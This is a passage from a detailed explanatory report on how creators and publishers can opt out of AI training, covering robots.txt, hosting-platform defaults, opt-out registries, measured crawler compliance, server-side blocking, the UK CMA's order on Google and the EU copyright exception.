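In principle the shared entry could help here, because it restricts how content is used rather than whether a crawler may visit. A developer could check the newspaper's current robots.txt file just before training and remove the newspaper's articles from an old archive. But according to KIberblick, the draft does not cover training data that companies have already collected, and Microsoft has said it will apply the new preferences as it crawls.

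After training, a developer cannot apply the newspaper's preferences to individual answers, because nobody can separate one article's influence from the rest of the model. Workshop participants gave the example of a creator who permits AI use but not military use. To respect that condition, a developer could leave the work out of its general model or train a separate model for each combination of conditions. Neither option appealed to the participants, and the number of models would grow with every new condition.

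The delay also favours developers when creators change their minds. Companies train models over long periods and cannot easily update them to reflect a new refusal.

The cause of distrust that participants mentioned most often was the lack of any way to monitor whether companies followed preferences. Some doubted that a signal would be enough without a way to enforce it or at least audit compliance. Yet participants broadly agreed that the IETF should start by standardising the message, rather than with enforcement, audits or ways to verify a crawler's identity. Gahnberg, however, had concluded from Do Not Track that a signal also needs outsiders who can check what its recipients do.

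## Can creators opt out when others run the site or hold a copy?

Creators can opt out on websites they control, but they often can't do so for copies of their work on websites that other people run. Once a copy is in an archive or a training dataset, opting out later may not affect it.

An artist cannot edit the robots.txt file of someone else's website, much as the cookie domain rule stopped the newspaper from deleting the advertising company's cookie. The reader wanted to stop a company from following them across many sites, and an artist may want to keep a picture out of training data wherever people have posted it, but in both cases control ends at a web address. The same-origin policy does not cause the artist's problem, because browsers apply that policy to code running on web pages, whereas a crawler requests pages directly from servers.

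### One illustration at three addresses

Suppose an illustrator posts a drawing of a heron on a personal website and on a portfolio platform, a website where artists show their work to clients. A fan then copies the picture from the platform to a page about birds in art.

On the personal website, the illustrator can refuse AI crawlers through robots.txt if the hosting company allows it. On the portfolio platform, the company that runs it decides. On the fan page, the fan or the fan's hosting company decides, and either may never have thought about AI training. Copyright law will often let the illustrator demand that the fan take the picture down, but the illustrator has to find the page first.

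*Considerations for opt-out compliance policies by AI model developers* (Keller, 2024) describes robots.txt and similar signals as location-based, because they cover whatever is at a particular web address. This makes them easy to use, since one rule can cover a whole website, including pictures the owner adds later. But only someone who controls the address can set one, and that person may not own the rights to the work. A fan who posts an illustrator's work on their own site could opt it out of AI training when the illustrator welcomes training, or leave it open to training against the illustrator's wishes.

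The illustrator's own website is not fully safe either. A web page normally contains links to pictures rather than the pictures themselves. If the fan links to the heron file on the illustrator's server instead of copying it, a crawler can find the link on the fan page without reading any page of the illustrator's site. Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping*, a post by the company that ran the "Do Not Train" registry, says that image-collecting software later downloads the files directly from such links and usually does not read robots.txt. The illustrator's refusal then has no effect, even though the only copy is on the illustrator's own server.

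Spawning's *One Size Does Not Fit All* points out that an opt-out on a musician's personal website does not cover a SoundCloud recording embedded there, because the file is on SoundCloud's servers.

### What hosting companies let artists do

Many artists do not fully control even their own websites. For *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2025), Liu, Luo and colleagues collected 1,182 personal websites from the directories of two American artists' associations. Most of the sites used one of a few hosting services. The researchers opened accounts with the most common services to see what customers could change in robots.txt, and checked how many of the artists' sites refused any AI crawler.

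| Hosting service | What the artist could change in robots.txt | Sites refusing an AI crawler |
|---|---|---|
| Squarespace | A switch for AI crawlers | 17% |
| Wix (paid) | The whole file | 0% |
| Adobe Portfolio, Weebly | A setting for search engines only | 0% |
| ArtStation, Wix (free), Shopify | Nothing | 0% |
| Carbonmade | Nothing | 100% |

Carbonmade refused GPTBot and CCBot for all its customers, so its artists were opted out whether or not they knew it. ArtStation, a portfolio platform and one of the two most common hosts, did not refuse any AI crawlers in robots.txt. But it made automated visitors pass a captcha-like test, and its terms said it did not license users' work for generative AI training. These measures, which the platform chose for its artists, may have given them some protection.

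Artists who could opt out seldom did. None of the artists using paid Wix had edited their robots.txt file, and the researchers found Wix's editing page confusing. Squarespace offered a single switch, but only 49 of the 293 artists using Squarespace had turned it on. The switch only added the names of ten AI crawlers to robots.txt, and crawlers it didn't name could ignore the file, yet Squarespace told customers that with the switch on, "your site won't be scanned to train AI models".

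Liu and colleagues also surveyed 203 artists, about two thirds of whom considered themselves professionals. 59% of the artists had never heard of robots.txt, and after reading a short explanation, 75% of those said they would be likely or very likely to use it. That is far more than the 17% of Squarespace customers who had used the switch, but the survey and the website count covered different groups, and people often don't do what they say they will.

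Of the 38 artists who had a personal website and had already heard of robots.txt, 27 had not used it, most often because they did not know how. Nine of the 38 had no control over the file, and five pointed out that they also posted their work on other platforms, which their own file could not cover.

The researchers recruited participants through professional networks and social media groups, and 83% had already done something to protect their work from AI. Some posted less or uploaded smaller images, and many used Glaze, a program that subtly alters a picture to make its style harder for AI to imitate. Artists who worry less about AI probably know even less about robots.txt than these participants did.

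### Platforms that opt out for their users

*Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) measured how often website owners leave the decision about AI training to a platform or hosting company. In October 2026, Lawenda's software visited all the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domains on lists drawn mainly from Common Crawl's archive, and reached 3,445,751 sites. Only 45,837 had any signal refusing AI training, such as a robots.txt group that bars a named AI crawler from the whole site. The share ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic.

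To find out who had set these opt-outs, Lawenda compared each robots.txt file with the standard files that platforms and hosting companies write for their customers. These companies' default settings produced between 15% and 78% of the opt-outs, depending on the country. Lawenda calls this delegated consent, a choice that a platform or other intermediary makes for its users.

The highest figure is mostly due to Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops. By default, its shops allow search and refuse AI training. Archived copies show that the line stating this appeared in the files of 23 of 25 sampled shops between mid-August and mid-September 2026. By October, about 60% of Shoptet's Czech and Slovak shops had it. The default produced 78% of all opt-outs on the Czech list and 70% on the Slovak one. Without it, the share of Czech sites opting out would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%, close to the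 German rate.

Settings that were on by default covered 60% to 95% of a company's sites, while settings that owners had to switch on covered at most 2.1%. Squarespace's switch, which 17% of the American artists had used, was on at 0.19% of its live sites in the five countries. Lawenda did not run an experiment, and an online shop may care less about AI training than an artist does. But different preferences are unlikely to explain most of such a large gap. Many owners probably never look at the setting.

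Consent platforms shaped cookie choices in a similar way, except that their banners often favoured data collection, whereas these defaults refuse it.

The 78% figure probably overstates the role of defaults on the Czech web as a whole. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so sites that refuse its crawler, CCBot, rarely appear on a list made from Common Crawl's archive. Lawenda measured this effect with a random sample of 10,000 domains from the complete Slovak registry. Of the sites that answered, 4.30% opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Slovak list. Defaults accounted for 30% of the opt-outs in the sample but 71% of those on the list. The study also could not detect sites that block AI crawlers at the network level without declaring it in a file, a service Cloudflare offers.

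Even so, few small sites seem to have written their own refusals. Popular sites opted out between 3.6 and 13 times as often as unranked ones. In a sample of the files that did not match a known company's standard text, 43% also looked machine-made. Large publishers have staff who can maintain a list of crawlers, while a person who runs a small site usually depends on what the hosting company provides.

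A platform that opts its customers out by default can protect thousands of people who would never have acted, but it may also opt out someone who would have agreed, such as a small shop that might want AI models to learn about its products. Courts have not settled whether a platform's default counts as the rightholder's own decision. A platform could instead ask each new customer to choose, as Cloudflare has done for new domains since July 2025. Asking gives better evidence of what the customer wants and still reaches people who would not have looked for the setting.

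A portfolio platform that refused AI crawlers by default would help the illustrator a great deal, but only with the copy on that platform, because the fan page would still be open to crawlers.

### From the fan page to a public dataset

Suppose CCBot visits the fan page in June. Common Crawl stores the page's text and code, including the link to the heron picture, but not the picture itself. The makers of an image dataset later search the archive for such links.

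LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, is essentially a table made in this way. According to Spawning, it has about 5.8 billion rows, each with a link to an image, a caption and details such as the probability that the image has a watermark. No column records the page where the link appeared, so the table does not show that the heron came from a fan page or who drew it. To train a model, a developer downloads the images from the links.

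The fan page's robots.txt determines whether Common Crawl may collect the link, and a later refusal does not change the June archive. Publishers have therefore sent legal opt-out requests to Common Crawl. In September 2025, Common Crawl (2025) published a list of these requests because many users of its data did not know about them. It has since marked the announcement as obsolete. Under the GDPR, a company often has to pass on a withdrawal of consent, but Common Crawl presented its list as a voluntary act of transparency. Such a list works only if developers check it and remove the material themselves.

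If the illustrator then persuades the makers of the dataset to delete the heron's row, the next version will not include it, but anyone who has already downloaded the table will still have it. Nobody can recall those copies, just as the newspaper could not control the data on the advertising company's servers.

Because LAION-5B contains links rather than pictures, a late refusal can still have some effect. If the link leads to the illustrator's own server, the illustrator can delete the file, and developers who have not yet downloaded it will get nothing. The server could also send them a different picture. Spawning's tool Kudurru did this when it detected mass downloads, so a link to a picture of a cactus might return one of a platypus. If the link leads to the portfolio platform or the fan's server, the illustrator needs the platform's or the fan's help.

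Writers do not have this second chance, because datasets such as C4 and FineWeb contain the text of web pages. Deleting an article from the newspaper's website does not remove it from an existing dataset.

Spawning's *Reflections on the Hamburg Court's Ruling on LAION* argues for checking opt-outs again just before training, because developers sometimes download the data months or years after a crawler collected the links. Spawning offered software for such checks, so it had a commercial interest in them, but the delay it describes is real. It acknowledges that rereading robots.txt for billions of links would take a lot of time and computing power. A developer using LAION-5B could at best check the server that holds the picture, because the table does not identify the fan page.

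### After a model has learned from the picture

As with the newspaper's article, the finished model holds no file of the heron for the developer to delete. *Human Made, Human Paid*, a Trichordist article for musicians, compares training to baking a cake, since nobody can take the eggs back out.

Researchers are working on machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. The most dependable method is still to retrain the model without the picture, which repeats some or all of the original expense. The developer would also need to find every copy, because removing the heron that came from the personal website achieves little if the fan's copy stays in the training data.

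In practice, a late opt-out therefore mainly affects future models. According to Spawning's *In the EU, Opt-outs Are the Way Forward*, Stability AI removed images listed in Spawning's registry before training Stable Diffusion 3 and Stable Cascade. This helped artists who had registered in time, but it did not change the versions people were already using.

Withdrawing consent to tracking was easier in one respect, because the advertising company kept a separate record under the number 48213 and could have erased it without rebuilding anything. An AI developer may be unable to undo the use of a picture in training at a reasonable cost. So opting out before training matters more than refusing tracking before the first cookie did.

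### Putting the refusal inside the file

A work-based opt-out identifies a work, such as a picture, rather than the address where it is posted. In principle, one refusal could cover copies on the personal website, the portfolio platform and the fan page. Keller finds that such opt-outs suit pictures, recordings and ebooks, which circulate as separate files. They are less practical for news pages and software code, which change often.

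The simplest method is to write the refusal into the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with the image. The illustrator can do this before uploading the heron picture, without asking the platform.

But if the platform strips the metadata, the fan's copy won't carry the refusal, and neither will a screenshot. It is hard to measure how often this happens, because a picture without metadata may never have had any. Metadata also can't help with copies that were online before the illustrator added the refusal.

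Scientific publishers have the same difficulty. Bakos (2025), in *Metadata for rights reservation & beyond*, presented the work of a group that included Elsevier, Springer Nature and Wiley. A reader may download an article and store it on another website, where a crawler can collect it without reading the publisher's robots.txt. The group wanted each article to be "self-protecting", but it was still asking whether metadata could survive when others shared the file.

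A file may also contain a different opt-out signal from the website hosting it. IPTC, which sets technical standards for news media, counts at least ten ways for publishers to refuse AI training. Its *AI preferences and opt-out signals* notes that these signals do not always agree. A developer that finds a refusal in the file's metadata but none in the website's robots.txt has to decide which one to follow.

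### Recognising the picture itself

A content fingerprint avoids the problem of lost metadata because software calculates it from the picture itself, so a copy has nearly the same code as the original. The leading candidate for AI opt-outs is the International Standard Content Code (ISCC), which became an international standard in 2024.

An ordinary checksum changes completely when someone saves a picture in a different format. The ISCC combines several codes, including one calculated from the content rather than the file's exact data. Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry*, a post that argues for the technology, states that the ISCC can recognise a work after compression, cropping and small edits.

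The fingerprint does not show whether the rightholder has opted out, so the system also needs a registry that links fingerprints to rightholders' choices. The illustrator would use software to calculate the heron picture's fingerprint, add it to the registry and mark the picture as opted out. A developer that had collected the fan's copy would calculate its fingerprint, search the registry and leave the picture out if it found a match.

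One entry could cover all three copies, including any the illustrator had never found. The illustrator could also change the choice later by updating the entry, without tracking down every file. Developers would see the new choice only if they searched the registry again, and models they had already trained would stay the same.

The developer needs a copy of the picture before it can calculate a fingerprint, so a registry of this kind can prevent training but not collection. An illustrator who wants to keep crawlers away from the picture would still need robots.txt or a technical barrier.

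*The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* argues that content recognition cannot reliably find opted-out works. It would miss altered versions, works contained in other works (such as the lyrics in a song recording), and works moved to a different medium (such as text in a screenshot). It would probably also miss a picture of a heron on a tote bag in the background of a photo.

These objections are strongest for music and text, where an unauthorised copy may share little with the original file. They matter less when a fan reposts the whole picture, the most common case in the heron example, but they still show that a registry may miss some copies. In 2024 Keller also noted that nobody had tested the ISCC on AI datasets with billions of works, or used it for opt-outs from text and data mining.

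### What happened to Spawning's registry

Spawning ran the best-known registry for AI opt-outs. Its website Have I Been Trained? let artists search LAION-5B for their pictures and select the ones they wanted to keep out of training. Developers could use Spawning's software to check the registry while downloading images.

The registry listed links rather than fingerprints. The illustrator would have had to find and separately register the links to the portfolio platform's copy and the fan's copy. Those entries would not have covered a new copy at another address.

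By March 2023 the registry had about 80 million opt-outs. Individuals had entered only about 40,000 of them through the search tool, according to Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023). The rest came through agreements with platforms such as ArtStation and large rightholders such as the stock image company Shutterstock. Here too, intermediaries' decisions had a far greater effect than individual artists' efforts.

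Spawning also proposed a file called ai.txt, which a website could use to state its choices for different types of media. IPTC's */ai.txt* found the file on the sites of four out of 502 news publishers.

Keller reports that Spawning apparently closed in 2025, and that both the file and the registry ended with it. Artists who relied on the registry could no longer count on new developers to find their refusals there. A line in robots.txt does not depend on one company in this way, but it covers only one website.

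### Could the EU run a registry?

The European Commission has studied whether the EU should set up its own opt-out registry. The study found existing opt-out methods "frequently fragmented, unevenly implemented and, in many cases, insufficiently effective in practice", according to Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*. It concluded that an EU registry using content fingerprints could be useful. Rightholders could keep using robots.txt and metadata alongside it.

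*EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs* (Preiss, 2026) describes a central search tool connected to industry or national bodies that would handle the registrations. Developers would not have to search every registry separately. A photographers' association, for example, could register its members' pictures in bulk, and individual artists could register their own work. The study recommended starting with a trial.

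Wolters Kluwer explains that, besides searching for fingerprints, developers could use the registry to find websites that had opted out and exclude them before crawling. Excluding websites this way would work much like robots.txt and have the same weakness when someone else runs the website.

The registry would not decide who owns a work, and a fingerprint shows that two pictures match but not who drew them. The fan could therefore register the heron by mistake, or someone could register thousands of other people's pictures. Keller expected any registry to need significant resources to check claims and settle conflicts. Strict checks would make false entries less likely but also make registration harder for the individual artists who already struggle with robots.txt.

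Britain's government considered a "do not train" registry in its 2024 consultation on AI and copyright. Respondents objected that opting out across many platforms and copies would heavily burden creators, especially individuals and small businesses. According to Pinsent Masons, the government has since shelved its wider plan to allow AI training unless rightholders opt out, and is gathering more evidence. A fingerprint registry would reduce the work of finding copies, but an artist with thousands of pictures would still have to register them or rely on an organisation to do it.

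Proposals for a European system continued into autumn 2026. *From a Registry to a Registry Ecosystem* (Keller and Posth, 2026) recommends a network of certified registries instead of a single database. It draws on 18 months of running CommonsDB, a public registry of works no longer under copyright. A network would depend less on one operator, which matters after the loss of Spawning's registry, but its members would have to share information reliably. CommonsDB is also an easier test than an opt-out registry would be, because nobody disputes the works it lists, while a false opt-out could restrict someone else's work.

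Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) also calls for an EU registry and an agreed standard for opt-outs. The organisation, which publishes free licences for sharing creative work, prepared these points for a Commission consultation on copyright that closed on 3 November 2026. The technology industry is more cautious. In *Copyright & AI*, Wham (2026) warns that requiring ineffective opt-out methods could make AI development in Europe harder and more expensive, and favours international standards instead.

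The Commission has not committed to building the registry. OPI's *New study on the establishment of an EU-level text and data mining* reports only that the Commission will consider possible next steps.

STM, an association of academic publishers, objects in *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry* that the registry would be expensive to build and maintain but wouldn't settle whether AI companies will comply. A registry could help a willing developer recognise the heron on the fan page, but the developer would still have to search for it and leave it out.

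## Do crawlers obey, and what can a site do if they do not?

In researchers' tests, most training crawlers run by large AI companies obeyed robots.txt, but many of the programs that fetch a page to answer a user's question did not. A publisher controls its server, so it can also refuse to send pages to crawlers that ignore robots.txt. But it can block only the crawlers it recognises, and it can lose readers by blocking some of them.

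### Crawlers that collect training data

Liu and colleagues, whose survey found that most artists had never heard of robots.txt, also tested whether AI crawlers obey it. They set up two websites. One site's robots.txt barred every crawler with an asterisk, and the other's barred AI crawlers by name. The researchers linked to both sites from their own web pages and recorded every request from September 2024 to March 2025.

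Nine AI crawlers visited unprompted, and seven of them obeyed the file. These included GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot, which the newspaper's sample file disallows by name, and crawlers run by Amazon, Apple and Meta. Bytespider, a crawler from TikTok's owner ByteDance, fetched the file but did not obey it. The ninth, ChatGPT-User, visited once without fetching the file. OpenAI uses it to fetch pages for people using ChatGPT, and the researchers could not tell why it had visited.

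The result is encouraging for a newspaper that mainly wants to refuse the best-known companies. It is weaker evidence about AI crawling in general, because the researchers could count only crawlers that identified themselves by a known name. Crawlers can also follow some robots.txt instructions but not others, as some did in a 2025 study led by Kim and cited in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (Seiden, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

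### Programs that fetch a page for one user

When someone asks a chatbot about knee pain, the chatbot may request the newspaper's article at that moment and use it to write an answer. AI companies disagree about whether robots.txt applies to such a visit. OpenAI says in its documentation that "robots.txt rules may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, the program it uses for these visits, because a person starts each request. Anthropic says its programs respect the file and makes no exception for these visits. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, does not address the question in its documentation.

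OpenAI's position has some logic, since an ordinary browser does not read robots.txt either. But a browser shows the reader the newspaper's page and its advertisements, while a chatbot may use the article to give an answer that makes visiting the page unnecessary.

For *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) put pages with secret codes on two of their servers between September and November 2026, asked AI services about the pages, and examined the server logs. Anthropic's crawler had read robots.txt in the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. OpenAI's crawler never requested the file, and the researchers found no sign that xAI's did. The test sites allowed every crawler, so the logs show which crawlers checked the rules but not which ones would have broken a ban.

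OpenAI did better in two other tests. When Liu and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Meta's assistant to visit their sites in November 2024, both read robots.txt and obeyed it. They also tested 23 crawlers that other companies ran for apps in ChatGPT's store, and 20 of those never requested the file. More recently, the trade publication Search Engine World gave 12 assistants one forbidden page each, and only ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity did not fetch it (*Do AI Assistants Actually Respect Your robots.txt?*). That test is weak evidence about any particular company because it used one page per assistant on a single site.

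The findings on ChatGPT may not contradict each other. Chen and colleagues reached OpenAI's service through its paid interface for software developers, while the trade publication used the chat app. OpenAI's program could also have relied on a copy of robots.txt fetched by another of the company's crawlers. Either way, the newspaper can't count on ChatGPT-User to stay out, because OpenAI has said that this crawler may not follow robots.txt.

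PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* reports a broader figure from TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI companies for access. TollBit sees traffic that academic researchers do not, but it gains customers when publishers believe that robots.txt has failed. Cloudflare and other companies that sell bot protection have the same interest when they publish traffic figures. *Cloudflare tightens AI crawler controls for publishers* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports Cloudflare's claim that automated programs now make more than half of all web requests. Even if accurate, that figure covers all automated traffic and does not measure how often AI crawlers disobey robots.txt.

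Wikimedia, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia, has less to gain from such reports. According to Chen and colleagues, it found that AI crawlers tend to request pages that people rarely read. Its regional servers do not keep copies of those pages, so the requests go to its main data centres, where they cost more to answer.

### Copies that outlast a refusal

An assistant that obeys robots.txt may still have an earlier copy of an article. Seiden and colleagues tested this with 20 websites that gave each crawler different details. One crawler might read that a fictional Alice came from New York, and another that she came from Los Angeles. If a chatbot later said she came from Los Angeles, its information had probably come through the second crawler.

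The researchers questioned 18 chatbots in this way. Some of them repeated details that only search engines' crawlers had received, so refusing an AI company's own crawler would not have kept the page out of their answers. Once a search engine or AI company had indexed a page, refusing crawlers in robots.txt or taking the site offline did little to keep the page out of chatbots' answers.

Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also used a page fetched for one customer to answer questions from others. OpenAI kept its copy for about half an hour, and the other two kept theirs for a day or more. These copies expire, unlike the archive that Common Crawl made in June, but the newspaper cannot delete them or see how many people received answers based on them.

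### Refusing to send the page

The newspaper had no control over the advertising company's tracking cookie or servers. A crawler, by contrast, gets nothing from the newspaper until the newspaper's own server responds. That server can return an error message, ask the visitor to prove that it is human, or send a different page. The newspaper does not need the crawler's cooperation if its server recognises the crawler.

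Many large sites already block AI crawlers at the server. In October 2024 Liu and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular websites with software that first identified itself as an ordinary browser and then as two Anthropic crawlers. On 14% of the sites, the server blocked the software when it used the crawlers' names but not when it used the browser's. The true share was probably higher, because the researchers excluded sites that blocked their software even under the browser's name. Only 2% of the blocking sites also refused these two crawlers by name in robots.txt, so counts based on that file miss most of these sites.

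Site owners can set up blocking rules on their own servers, but many leave the work to Cloudflare, whose network receives visitors' requests before they reach a customer's site. Cloudflare says that more than 20% of web domains use it. It has offered a single switch to block AI crawlers since July 2024, according to The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls*. In December 2024 it added a tool that turns a site's robots.txt rules, which crawlers can ignore, into firewall rules that Cloudflare enforces, as PPC Land's *Blocking AI crawlers doesn't stop citations* explains.

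When Liu and colleagues tested Cloudflare's switch for blocking AI crawlers, it blocked 17 of them. Cloudflare did not publish the list, so customers could not tell which crawlers it missed. The researchers found the switch active on only 107 (5.7%) of 1,875 popular sites that used Cloudflare.

Cloudflare has since relied less on owners finding the switch. Since July 2025 it has asked the owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers. In July 2026 it divided the choice into search, training and "agent" traffic, which includes programs such as ChatGPT-User that act for a person. It also announced new defaults for domains joining from 15 September 2026. Lee and Becker explain in *Your site, your rules*, a post on Cloudflare's blog, that these sites would block training and agent traffic on pages with advertisements but admit search crawlers. Cloudflare reasons that the owner of a page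 with advertisements wants people to see it.

Customers on the free plan can use these controls, according to Cloudflare's *New options to manage AI traffic* (2026). A small publisher can therefore block crawlers without hiring an engineer, but only on a domain it controls. The illustrator could use Cloudflare for the personal website, but not for the portfolio platform or the fan page.

Blocking crawlers at the server, like blocking third-party cookies in Safari and Firefox, doesn't depend on the other company's goodwill. Both work best as defaults, which a few companies set for millions of people. But a browser can block a tracking technique without knowing who is using it, while a server has to distinguish crawlers from readers, because both make ordinary requests for the article. Someone who blocks a tracking cookie can usually still read the page, whereas a newspaper that blocks a crawler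 withholds the page itself and loses any readers the crawler's owner might have sent.

### How can a server tell who is asking?

Most servers first identify a crawler by the name in its request. Anyone can use any name, so a request under the name GPTBot may not come from OpenAI. Some companies publish the IP addresses their crawlers use, which lets a server check where a request came from. Liu and colleagues found that OpenAI, Amazon and Apple did so, but Anthropic and ByteDance did not.

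A newer proposal, Web Bot Auth, uses digital signatures. The crawler's operator publishes one of a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the other secret. The crawler signs its requests with the secret key, and the website uses the published key to check the signature. An impostor that calls itself GPTBot would fail this check because it cannot produce OpenAI's signature.

A signature proves who sent a request, but not what the sender will do with the page. It is most useful to a newspaper that wants to admit a few crawlers and refuse the rest. It does not help a site detect a crawler that doesn't sign its requests, because readers' browsers don't sign theirs either.

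Crawlers that do not identify themselves are therefore the main limit on blocking. Chen and colleagues found that xAI's program did not identify itself, and Seiden and colleagues found that many chatbots' crawlers did not either. A server can look for other signs of automation, but a stricter filter is more likely to turn away real readers. Lee and Becker acknowledge that small operators may have good reasons to stay private, and that identification will not suit the entire web.

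Cloudflare blocks unverified crawlers by default, and marks a crawler as verified if its operator represents it truthfully and does not abuse its access. This gives companies that want to crawl the sites of Cloudflare's many customers a reason to comply, but it also lets one private company decide which crawlers much of the web will recognise.

### What a refusal can cost

A newspaper can block GPTBot and still admit OAI-SearchBot, but Google and Apple each use one crawler for both training and search. If the newspaper's server blocks Googlebot, its articles may disappear from Google Search. To stay in the results and opt out of training, the newspaper has to admit Googlebot and rely on Google to honor the Google-Extended entry in robots.txt. Liu and colleagues point out that blocking cannot replace this voluntary signal when one crawler serves both purposes.

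Cloudflare announced that from 15 September 2026 it would treat a crawler with several purposes according to the strictest setting that applied to any of them. Sites that had chosen to block training would then also block Googlebot, Applebot and BingBot, unless the owner had asked to keep the earlier arrangement. Lee and Becker present the rule as pressure on Google, Apple and Microsoft to separate their crawlers by purpose. Until they do, an owner who overlooked the announcement could lose search traffic.

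Refusing AI crawlers can also reduce a site's audience, even if the site still allows search crawlers. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) studied news publishers that refused AI crawlers through robots.txt. PPC Land reports that these publishers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. The decline appeared in data on people's browsing, so lost crawler visits don't fully explain it. However, the publishers chose to refuse, so they may have differed from other publishers in ways that also affected their traffic.

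A publisher that refuses AI crawlers may still appear in AI answers. PPC Land also describes a study by BuzzStream, a marketing software company, which suggests that some AI systems take titles and short extracts from search results without visiting the page. A newspaper that refuses both OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User gives up its place in ChatGPT's search results, but OpenAI may still fetch its articles when a user asks about them.

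Staying in AI search may also bring a site few readers. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a file where sites could set conditions for AI access, cites figures on Google searches that *Fetch, Read, Reuse* traces to the Pew Research Center. When an AI summary appeared, people clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits and a source inside the summary in 1%. When no summary appeared, they clicked an ordinary result in 15%. Pew inferred who had seen a summary by rerunning the recorded searches, so it may have misclassified some. Searches that produce a summary may also be ones that need only a short answer.

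### Google's controls and the regulators

Until 2026, publishers could not refuse Google's AI summaries without also leaving its search results. Google-Extended did not cover those summaries. In June 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority ordered Google to offer a separate choice.

The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) covers Google's use of pages collected for search in training, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and grounding. Google must let publishers withhold individual pages or whole sections from grounding in search, and may not lower their ranking for doing so. Google must also explain how it uses their pages, credit them clearly in AI answers and give them figures on how users engage with their content there.

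The CMA's first proposal did not cover fine-tuning. The CMA added it after publishers objected that Google could fine-tune a model on their articles even if they had refused grounding. Some publishers also wanted separate controls for AI Overviews, the summaries above the search results, and AI Mode, which gives longer answers. They feared that Google would make them accept both to appear in the more prominent one. The CMA was not convinced that such detailed controls were needed.

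The regulator also considered making Google separate its crawlers, but chose the controls instead. If Google had a separate AI crawler, the newspaper could have blocked it on its own server. Under the order, Googlebot still collects the articles, and Google has to carry out the newspaper's refusal. The newspaper depends on Google to comply, much as a Californian who uses Global Privacy Control depends on each website to comply, but in both cases the company is legally required to do so and answers to a regulator.

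According to the CMA, Google has nine months, until early March 2027, to make all the changes and must publish a compliance report every six months during the first year. CBINEWS's *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (2026) reports that Google began by testing the opt-out with a limited number of British sites. Stan's *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (2026) reports that the company plans to offer it worldwide. Control over individual pages will take longest, and PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt-out rights today* reports that Google told the CMA it would need the full nine months to provide it.

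The European Commission has been investigating Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode under competition law since 2025, partly because publishers had no way to refuse them. It has now sent publishers a questionnaire asking whether Google's new opt-out is good enough, with replies due by 28 August (Reuters, 2026, *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out*). The answers may decide whether the Commission accepts the opt-out, according to *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026).

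### Charging crawlers for access

A site that can block a crawler can also charge for access. Cloudflare introduced pay-per-crawl in July 2025, at first for selected customers. ITPro's *Cloudflare says AI companies have been scraping content without limits* explains that publishers set a price, which a crawler's operator must pay before the crawler can collect their content. The service depends on blocking, since an operator that can get the content for free has little reason to pay.

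Charging for each visit poorly suits how AI companies reuse pages. If one visit supplies answers to a thousand people, the newspaper is still paid only once. Chen and colleagues point out that the publisher cannot find out how many answers a visit served. In July 2026 Cloudflare began moving towards payment when content appears in AI results, working with the AI search companies You.com and Ceramic.ai. These payments would better reflect an article's value. But the newspaper would need reliable records of use from the companies that owe it money, whereas it can count visits on its own server.

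Really Simple Licensing, a standard developed mainly by American publishers, lets a site publish machine-readable terms on permitted uses, licences and payment. The group behind it released version 1.0 in November 2025, with support from Cloudflare and other companies that deliver web traffic. The standard also includes ways to authorise a crawler that has accepted the terms. But unless a server blocks other crawlers, the terms are only a request, as robots.txt is.

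Keller objects to both schemes. When Cloudflare provides the signal, the block and the payment system, it becomes a gatekeeper between websites and AI companies. Really Simple Licensing first took its list of uses from the standards group's draft vocabulary but later adopted Cloudflare's terms. Keller sees this as a sign that infrastructure companies can shape the rules faster than a standards body can agree on them.

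Keller also expects licensing to favour organisations that can manage contracts, payments and risk. A large newspaper has lawyers and an archive that an AI company may want, while the illustrator has neither. Among buyers, a large AI developer can pay thousands of websites more easily than a university or a new competitor. If every automated visit needs a paid agreement, people may lose uses of public web pages that copyright law allows.

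Cloudflare's free plan addresses part of this objection because it lets a small site block crawlers as easily as a large one can, but it does not give the small site the same bargaining power. An AI company may pay for a national newspaper's reporting but do without one illustrator's drawing. Lee and Becker themselves write that a small site's first problem is getting people to find it. If it blocks a crawler that also brings visitors, the visitors it loses may be worth more than any fee it could charge.

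## Does the law make AI training opt-outs binding?

In the European Union, a developer that ignores an AI training opt-out may infringe copyright, even though nothing technical forces a crawler to obey robots.txt. The opt-out counts only if it takes a form the law accepts, and European courts have disagreed about which forms qualify. The United States has no equivalent rule. In both places, a creator who wants to sue needs evidence that the developer copied the work, which is often hard to get.

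### How an opt-out gains legal force

Collecting the newspaper's article for training involves copying it, which normally requires permission under copyright law. Article 4(1) of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes an exception that lets a developer copy works it has lawful access to for text and data mining. Under Article 4(3), the exception does not apply if the rightholder has expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for material on the public web.

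If the newspaper has validly reserved its rights, the normal rule applies again, so a company needs a licence to copy the article for commercial training, and the newspaper can sue if the company copies it without one. A line in robots.txt may exercise a legal right, as a Global Privacy Control signal does in California, even though crawlers can technically ignore it.

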